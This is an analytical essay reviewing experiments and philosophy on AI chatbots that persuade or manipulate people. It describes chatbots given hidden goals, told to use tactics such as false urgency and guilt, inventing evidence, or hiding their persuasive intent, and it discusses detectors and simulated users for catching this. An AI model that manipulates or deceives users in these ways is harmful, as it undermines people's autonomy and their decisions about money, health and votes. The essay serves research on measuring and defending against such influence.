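Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the AI offers Bob difficult music, which he dislikes at first and comes to love. Few people would call him a victim, although R has the same values as before. So we cannot tell from the wishes alone which changes are harmful. We also seem to care about what he came to want and how the AI got him to want it.

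### Can manipulation be wrong whatever comes of it?

On a rival view, the way an AI changes someone's belief can by itself make the influence wrong. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that fewer would agree if told that 10% die. Even if the operation is the right choice and the patient recovers, people still argue about whether the surgeon manipulated the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target.

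Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that romance is valuable even though it involves a fair amount of manipulation. A defender of autonomy can reply that people who choose based on false information are less able to get what they want. Claudia Mills thinks the wrong lies in the manipulator's attitude to reasons, which is that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Robert Noggle argues that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, and is bad because mistakes are bad. Critics doubt that this explains why being manipulated can feel like a violation.

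Whichever explanation is right, the view handles several of the cases above better than outcome-based standards do. The chatbot that talked the man into the fraudulent fund wronged him, regardless of what his brother-in-law would have done. A chatbot that debunks a false theory with an invented study wrongs the person it corrects, even though that person ends up closer to the truth.

It also means that the transcript alone is sometimes enough to show process harm. When Costello and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, 89% of the claims it made in support were false. A fact-checker can read one of those transcripts and confirm that the chatbot presented fabricated evidence as genuine, without knowing what the participant believed afterwards.

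### How much of the process is visible in the text?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence that someone deliberately hides from the person they are influencing. It discusses the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers understand roughly why the warnings are there, so nothing important is hidden. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. The public would then rightly feel manipulated, even though the packets looked the same.

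The purpose behind a chatbot's reply can be just as hard to see. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants, who did not see those instructions during the conversation. Someone reading only the replies would not see them either.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden, as guilt trips show. For Klenk, manipulators are careless, in that they do not care whether their method shows the other person any real reason to do what they want. This account suits AI systems better because it doesn't require a secret plan. But carelessness is no easier to detect from the text alone than intent is. The same tearful appeal may come from a charity that has checked that its story is true and relevant, or from one that uses whatever brings in the most money.

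The best evidence about intent or carelessness is often in the developer's files. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked document that reportedly described how advertisers on Facebook could reach teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. Facebook denied offering tools to target people this way. If the report was right, the practice was manipulative, though each advertisement might have looked ordinary.

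Even on Susser and colleagues' account, the effect on the target still matters. They hold that manipulation, like deception, has to succeed to count, and that proving it succeeded may take evidence about the target that nobody can get. They therefore turn to *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This lets them condemn a practice without proving that it worked on anyone in particular. But what is reasonable to expect depends on how people usually respond to such strategies, and finding that out requires studying people.

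## How do experiments show that an AI changed what people believe or do?

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They recruited 10,101 people through websites that pay for small tasks. The US finance experiment shows how they inferred the effects of a conversation.

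### One participant's session

Suppose a woman called Dana signs up for a study. She reads that she is testing an AI investment platform, and sees descriptions of a steady fund and a riskier one that might grow much faster. She says how she would split an imaginary $1,000 between them to make the most money over five years. She puts 60% in the steady fund, and the researchers record this as her starting belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

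The software then randomly assigns her to one of three groups. The first group turns over six cards, three in favour of one fund and three against the other. The second chats with Gemini, which has hidden instructions to steer people towards one of the funds without inventing information or deceiving them. The third chats with a version of Gemini that is also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. Conversations last at least five exchanges.

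Afterwards, Dana splits the $1,000 again. If her chatbot was promoting the riskier fund, the researchers count a *belief flip* if she now puts most of the money there. If it was promoting the steady fund, which she already preferred, they count a *strengthened belief* if she moves at least half of the remaining money into it, bringing its share to 80% or more. These cut-offs make the results easy to count but discard a lot of information. For example, a rise in someone's support for a policy from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, even though a rise from 5 to 45 does not.

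Dana then has two chances to act on her choice. She can ask to talk to a professional adviser about investing her own money the same way. She also receives an extra dollar, which she can keep or stake on her chosen split. According to the instructions, a replay of past market data will double, return or halve the stake. There is no replay, but she learns this only in a debriefing at the end, so while deciding she has every reason to think that real money depends on her decision.

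The other experiments followed the same plan. In the policy experiments, people rated a proposal, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a gentler one that takes over an hour. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or spend part of their bonus on a few days' supply. The researchers had made up the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups.

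### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In 644 cases in the finance experiments, the chatbot with manipulative instructions promoted the fund that the person already preferred, or either fund if they had no preference. Of these people, 316 strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or about 0.96. Among comparable people who read the cards, 99 strengthened their belief and 489 did not, for odds of about 0.20. The odds ratio is the chatbot group's odds divided by the card group's, which is 4.76.

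An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better or worse than the cards. In the chatbot group, 49% of people strengthened their belief, compared with 17% in the card group, so people who used the chatbot were about three times as likely to do so. The odds ratio of 4.76 is higher because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is common.

In the table below, an asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1, so that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

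| Outcome | Chatbot's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Hidden goal | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief strengthened | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Belief flipped | Hidden goal | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Belief flipped | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Hidden goal | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
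| Signed petition or sought advice | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Committed money | Hidden goal | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |
| Committed money | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |

The chatbots affected beliefs most in finance and least in health, where the chatbot given only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Telling the chatbot to manipulate people often made little difference. In the policy experiments, that instruction more than tripled the share of replies containing manipulative tactics, but the researchers detected no extra effect on what people believed or did.

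### Compared with what?

When told to manipulate people, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of a smaller share of them in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). The odds ratio in the table is still highest for finance because the cards strengthened beliefs in only 17% of people there, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have worked so well because they looked like reviews from other users ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), whereas the finance cards looked like summaries of analysts' opinions. They also found that people rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others, possibly because of Gemini's safety rules on medical topics. Belief flips are better evidence that the chatbot was especially persuasive about finance. When told to manipulate people, it flipped the beliefs of 65% of those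 it argued against in finance, 55% in health and 49% in policy.

The right control group depends on what the researchers want to know. Comparing a persuasive conversation with a chat about something unrelated measures the conversation's whole effect. Comparing it with reading one-sided cards measures what the chatbot adds, including the extra time and the chance to ask questions as well as any manipulation. Researchers would need a group that talked to a chatbot trying to help them decide to measure how much worse a manipulative chatbot is than an honest one. Akbulut and colleagues ran such conversations only with simulated users, so their experiments cannot show how much harm a customer would avoid if a bank replaced a chatbot that had a hidden goal with one that had none.

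The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for something or commit money. However, these comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only read cards, so they show that Indians responded differently to the experiments as a whole, not necessarily that the chatbot influenced them more or less. Indian participants also considered different policy questions, such as farm subsidies and the employment status of gig workers. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, which seems right, though the reasons are unclear.

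### Opinions and actions

People risk nothing by moving a slider, so researchers often add a test of behaviour. In the policy experiments, the chatbots clearly changed opinions, but the effect on donations was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In finance, people who talked to a chatbot were more likely to stake their extra dollar. This result is hard to interpret because they staked it on their own final split, whether or not they had followed the chatbot's advice. Someone who argued with the chatbot and became surer of the opposite view would also have counted towards this result.

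Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI led people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

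In the first experiment, how much a chatbot changed opinions had almost no relation to how many signatures it produced, with a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the smallest rise in signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others produced the largest rise, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

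With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the results are a good reason not to treat a change of opinion as a stand-in for a change in behaviour. A chatbot could do a lot of harm by getting people to act on views they already hold, and an opinion survey would miss it.

### What participants suspect and what they choose between

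People who work out what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call these *demand effects*. Akbulut and colleagues tried to avoid them with cover stories, such as the investment platform. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by contrast, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

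Such knowledge could bias the results in either direction, because some people will go along and others will resist. People's beliefs about the chatbot can also affect the results. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. A company that tested its chatbot under a neutral name might therefore get a different result from one that used its own brand.

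Inventing the products gives researchers more control. Nobody has a favourite brand of a supplement that doesn't exist, or a relative who recommends it, so participants start out with similar knowledge. Using invented products also protects them from real losses. But in ordinary life, people often have their own preferences and advice from family, and they can look a product up. Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants from doing so by not letting them leave the browser window. It may be much easier for a chatbot to sway someone who has nothing else to rely on.

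Because the funds were fictitious, there was also no right choice for Dana. The experiments can show that a chatbot changed people's choices, but not that the new choices were worse. The researchers call their measure *persuasive efficacy* because honest persuasion may have caused some of the changes. They use it as a proxy for outcome harm, assuming that a chatbot able to move people towards an arbitrary goal could also move them towards a harmful one. This is reasonable for small decisions, though people might resist more if their savings were at stake.

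### Chatbots against champion debaters

Researchers can also judge how persuasive a chatbot is by comparing it with people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

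The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could prepare and compete for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. On average, the AI models moved opinions about 14 points towards their assigned side, 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. That narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. In these experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

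In another experiment, the AI outperformed 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points, though the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. Actual donations are better evidence of influence over behaviour than stated intentions, although giving away part of a bonus that has just arrived is easier than committing to a monthly direct debit.

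The contest probably favoured the AI somewhat. Canvassers normally talk to people rather than type, and the platform stopped them from pasting in prepared text. Persuaders and participants were also strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot would persuade people better than a friend or a family doctor would.

Dropouts can also bias a randomised experiment if one treatment drives away more of the people it would have failed to persuade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 4–5% of participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a final answer, and in two of the experiments the rate differed between groups. The researchers recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the people who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

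Outsiders can recheck the statistics, because the data and code are public, but they cannot read most of the conversations. The researchers have released only 24 transcripts because the conversations often contain personal details and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive AI.

### Speed and quantity

The AI models wrote nearly 300 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. Its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

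This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast. The reason writing more was so effective is less clear. The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the limits also changed the length of replies and the delay before them, and a participant who waits 90 seconds has time to think of objections. Even if the claims were what persuaded people, participants may have weighed each one, or may simply have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case. Weighing each claim is much closer to rational persuasion than judging a case by the length of the list.

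False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In the first conspiracy experiment, too, people's ratings of the chatbot were a poor guide to whether it had misled them.

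An earlier set of experiments had linked persuasiveness with inaccuracy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which moved them by 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved people by about 3 points more, which gives a rough idea of how much conversation adds to reading.

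The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the chatbots. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, although many people worry about personalised persuasion. Instructing a chatbot to supply facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. For two open-source models, one small and one large, having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies added a similar amount on average.

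Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 claims. The training and prompting methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. In light of the later experiments, a likelier explanation than lies being more persuasive than facts is that a chatbot pushed to produce more claims makes more mistakes, and readers mostly fail to notice them. A developer who trains a model only for persuasiveness may still unintentionally produce one that misinforms people.

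### Voters, and differences between models

Chatbots shift some opinions much more than others. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations shifted preferences by only 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, with the largest effect on people who initially opposed the AI's candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm opinions on the issue. The researchers also ran experiments in Canada and Poland. Across the three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers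 had instructed all of them to stick to the facts.

Results also vary between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on immigration and the minimum wage. In the first, AI conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. They planned a similar comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They moved the participants who saw the blank page into the control group and used an earlier study's estimate of the video's effect, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants.

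These percentages can't be compared with the points in Hackenburg's experiments on policy opinions. Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported a policy at all, so 20 points means 20 more supporters in every hundred people. Someone who goes from neutral to mildly in favour counts as much as someone who goes from strongly against to strongly in favour. Hackenburg's experiments measured how far the average rating moved. The same conversation could have a large effect on one measure and a small effect on the other, depending on how many people started near the middle.

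In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded the most people, with an average effect of 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The gap between Claude and Grok is fairly clear on the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are too close to rank.

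The ranking also depends on the models' instructions. With a plain instruction to persuade, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude, with an effect of 20.4 points to Claude's 17.4. Half of the conversations instead used an instruction to supply facts and evidence, which had worked well in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments. This raised Claude's effect to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's to 11.0. A safety test that used only one instruction could therefore have put either model first, and a ranking of models from 2025 may not hold for their successors.

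### Conversations that people were paid to have

Together, these experiments leave little doubt that a conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe and, in some cases, what they do. But each measured the effect of a conversation that researchers paid people to have. The effect of offering the same chatbot to the public would also depend on how many people started talking to it and how long they continued.

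In the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any money, yet they stayed for seven on average. That suggests people find these conversations interesting once they have begun. It is weaker evidence about people who would never have signed up, or who would have closed the window as soon as politics came up.

Campaign videos can have much larger effects in experiments than political advertising has in real campaigns. Chen and colleagues' immigration video increased the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points among people who were paid to watch it and asked for their opinion straight afterwards. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Part of the gap is because votes are harder to change than opinions on tuition fees, but much of it probably comes from inattention,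 competing messages and the time between seeing an advert and voting. The effects of AI persuasion also fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating and canvassing experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Outside an experiment, people also choose which chatbots they talk to. A campaign that put a persuasive chatbot on its website would mostly attract people who already agreed with the campaign. Judging by the petition experiments, the chatbot might change few of their opinions and still get many of them to act.

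## How well do manipulative tactics in the text predict the effect on the reader?

Testing every new version of a chatbot on thousands of people would be slow and expensive. It would be much cheaper to have a language model search the chatbot's replies for *manipulative cues*, which are recognisable tactics such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline. The search can take minutes. But it could replace experiments on people only if conversations with more cues also changed people more.

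### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this on 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each asked GPT-4o for advice on an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. The researchers paired each question with a belief that a company might want its users to hold. For the question about loneliness, the belief was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Participants rated the belief paired with their question from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging five to ten rounds of messages with the chatbot.

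The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. In two, the chatbot gave balanced advice. In two others, it had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it. In the last two, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, such as encouraging healthy coping. One chatbot in each pair tailored its replies to a profile of the participant that included their age, personality and moral values. At every turn, the chatbots with hidden aims also received three randomly chosen tactics, such as flattery, guilt or an appeal to what everyone else is doing, and could use one or none.

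People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, though many people's ratings hardly moved. Those whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, so there was influence for a detector to find.

### Detectors and belief change

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score all the conversations using instructions from tools that other researchers had developed to detect manipulation or judge persuasion in different material. MentalManip came from work on film dialogue, CLAIM from work on courtroom transcripts, AI-LieDar from tests of whether AI agents lie, and PersuSafety from tests of unethical persuasion by language models. The table shows how closely each score tracked the size of people's belief change, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

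| What the detector scores | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness (PersuSafety) | 0.137 |
| Any unethical strategy (PersuSafety) | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| Lying (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (CLAIM) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (MentalManip) | −0.022 |

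With this many conversations, chance alone could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.06 in either direction, so only the 0.137 correlation stands out. It is for the only score that measures how persuasive the conversation was overall, rather than problems with it. That score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how far people moved (0.137 squared is 0.019).

The test put the detectors at somewhat of a disadvantage. It counted belief change in either direction, so people who moved away from the chatbot's position looked the same as people who moved towards it. Some of the change between the before and after ratings also had causes other than the conversation. Tactics are hard to label even for people, and two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55% of 98 chatbot messages. Errors like these pull correlations towards zero. But the persuasiveness score was tested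 against the same noisy belief ratings and still showed a detectable relationship, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to fully explain the detectors' results.

The annotators had less trouble recognising when a chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim. In a sample of 17 conversations, their ratings of how strongly the chatbot did so almost perfectly separated the chatbots that had a hidden aim from the neutral ones.

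### Predicting the change directly

Shen and colleagues tested whether language models could do better by reading the whole conversation and predicting the person's final belief rating. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 the transcript, the belief in question and the person's starting rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far higher than for any of the detectors.

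GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.46. Squaring that gives about 0.21, so its predictions accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in how people's beliefs changed. Its typical error, calculated with extra weight on large misses, was 20 points on the 100-point scale. Predicting the average change for everyone, without using the transcripts, would have given a typical error of about 22 points, which is the *standard deviation* (SD) of the changes, a measure of how widely they were spread.

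The comparison looks worse for the models when measured by average absolute error. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 15.7 points, the average distance people moved. DeepSeek's predictions (15.6) were about as good as that forecast, and those from Gemini (15.9) and Llama (16.6) were slightly worse. The predictions contained information about who would move more and in which direction, but they were poor estimates of how far any one person would move.

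Some of that information probably didn't come from the chatbot's words. The starting rating alone helps with prediction, because someone who begins at 95 has little room to go up. The transcripts also included the participants' own messages, and one like "that makes sense, I'll try it" reveals the chatbot's effect directly. A safety team with only the chatbot's half of the conversation would presumably predict less accurately.

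Accuracy also depended on the kind of influence. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and a profile of the user. When the chatbot had a profile and a helpful aim, the four models' correlations were 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that reactions are easier to predict when persuasion is more overt. If so, these predictions would be least useful for the subtle influence that a safety team is most likely to miss when reading the text.

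Giving the models the participant's profile barely helped. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. This weakens the case that a detailed enough picture of the reader would make it possible to judge a text's effect by checking the text. However, the profiles described broad traits such as age, income and personality, and a person's existing knowledge of investing may matter much more to how they take investment advice.

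### More tactics, similar effects

Correlations between manipulative tactics and belief change are hard to interpret because a chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to. It might try guilt only after someone has rejected its other arguments, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little. Researchers could test this more fairly by varying how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics and measuring whether people respond differently.

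Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that had only a hidden goal or to one that also had instructions to manipulate them. In the policy experiments, they used a language model to search every reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform.

| Policy experiments | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
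| Replies containing a cue | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People whose belief strengthened | 55% | 56% |
| People whose belief flipped | 46% | 49% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 39% | 40% |
| People who agreed to donate | 15% | 15% |

All four differences in what people believed or did were small enough to be due to chance. The instruction to manipulate did detectably affect strengthened beliefs in finance and flipped beliefs in health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments, so we can't tell whether additional cues were responsible.

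Individual cues also correlated with different outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. A detector that only counted cues would therefore add together tactics that may have opposite effects. These patterns are tentative because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they examined, and the chatbot may have chosen its tactics in response to how the person was already reacting.

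An earlier trial found much the same about explicit tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. The harmful trackers included one that probably did not exist and a cheap one with expensive subscription fees.

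Participants talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had the hidden aim of steering participants towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden aim alone and 41.5% with the added strategies, compared with 12.8% for the neutral chatbot. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative chatbots. The neutral chatbot's rate was either 28% or 36%; the paper's results section and abstract give different figures.

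Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but their trial supports the narrower conclusion that giving a model a list of strategies adds little. The chatbot without the list still had the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities, so it may have used many of the same tactics anyway. With only about 40 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

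The list of strategies may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants whose chatbot had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called the chatbot helpful.

People are also bad at spotting influence even when they know to look for it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots promoted sponsored products and participants then tried to identify them. When the chatbot was trying to persuade them, only about 18% of the products they picked out were sponsored. When it was also told to hide its persuasive intent, the figure fell to 9.5%. A company could give its chatbot the same instruction, so a lack of obvious cues may just mean that the chatbot is hiding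 them.

### Simulated readers

Another cheap option is to run the experiment with a language model in place of the human participants. The model generates the user's side of a conversation with the chatbot, then records whether the simulated user's opinion has changed. A company could test thousands of conversations overnight this way without exposing anyone to manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated users who had different levels of expertise and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% from the chatbot given only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people. The gap may be due partly to how simulated users behave and partly to the prompts, since the researchers could make the chatbot more adversarial when no real person was at risk. The simulation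 correctly showed which chatbot used manipulative cues more often, but it overestimated how often real users would encounter them.

The simulated user's belief is even harder to trust. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models then played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than real posters did, and more to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new. Some posters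 may never have read the replies they left unmarked, so the models' true error rates were probably slightly lower.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by showing everyone the same material. In the study, 391 British people read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income, and gave their opinions before and after. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's real starting opinion, demographics and personality. Five of the six showed no detectable lean in either direction on average, which is a good result if only the average matters. But the simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relationship to the participants' own. Participants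 disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, whereas each model tended to favour the same ones regardless of which participant it was simulating.

The simulations also depended heavily on being given people's real starting opinions. When the models had to predict these from a person's demographics and personality, all six produced final opinions that differed systematically from the real ones. So even the better simulations require a survey of real people first.

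Simulated users can also be far too easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated people against a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, this repetition moved one simulated person by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments had moved the same simulated person by less than one. With one type of simulated user, this persuader ranked first, ahead of five leading language models.

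It came last against a simulator that Moore and colleagues had designed differently. That simulator keeps a network of related beliefs, such as whether short videos shorten attention spans and whether social media makes people stupid. Each argument shifts the probability of the beliefs it bears on, and the change spreads through the network. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated the resulting conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 65 for ordinary simulations. The new simulator resists silly arguments much better than ordinary ones, but it was only slightly more accurate at reproducing the beliefs of real people who had started from similar positions.

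Simulated users can also give misleading results in tests that don't involve persuasion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real people using an AI agent to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and rarely became frustrated in a realistic way, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A manipulation test could go wrong in the same way, since a real customer irritated by a sales pitch can leave.

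### What the detectors are still good for

Detectors can be useful without predicting belief change, because process harm matters in itself. A company, for example, has good reason to stop its chatbot from inventing deadlines whether or not customers believe them. Shen and colleagues also say that identifying manipulative language is worthwhile but is a different task from predicting its effect.

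MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark that measures conduct in this way. Language models play teenage and adult users in 48,540 conversations with ten chatbots, and another model judges whether a particular good or bad behaviour occurred. In emotional conversations, the chatbots avoided encouraging the user to keep talking to them only 1.7% of the time. This is worth knowing because lonely people use chatbots, but the benchmark's developers state that its scores are "not direct measures of downstream effects on users".

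Manipulative conduct is also hard to identify in borderline cases. The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of largely borderline cases, its labels matched those of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. A few experts also labelled some of these cases. After accounting for chance, their labels agreed only slightly with the model's and not at all with the ordinary raters'. A company could use such a detector to catch flagrant manipulation, but should expect disagreement over less clear cases.

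Weak correlations across conversations also don't rule out a useful ranking of models. Suppose manipulative cues appear in half of all conversations and move people an average of 3 points further in the direction the chatbot is pushing. If belief change also varies for other reasons with an SD of 22 points, its correlation with cues will be only about 0.07, which a study of 1,035 people could easily miss. Yet a chatbot that always used cues would move people 3 points further than one that never did, and that could matter a great deal across millions of users.

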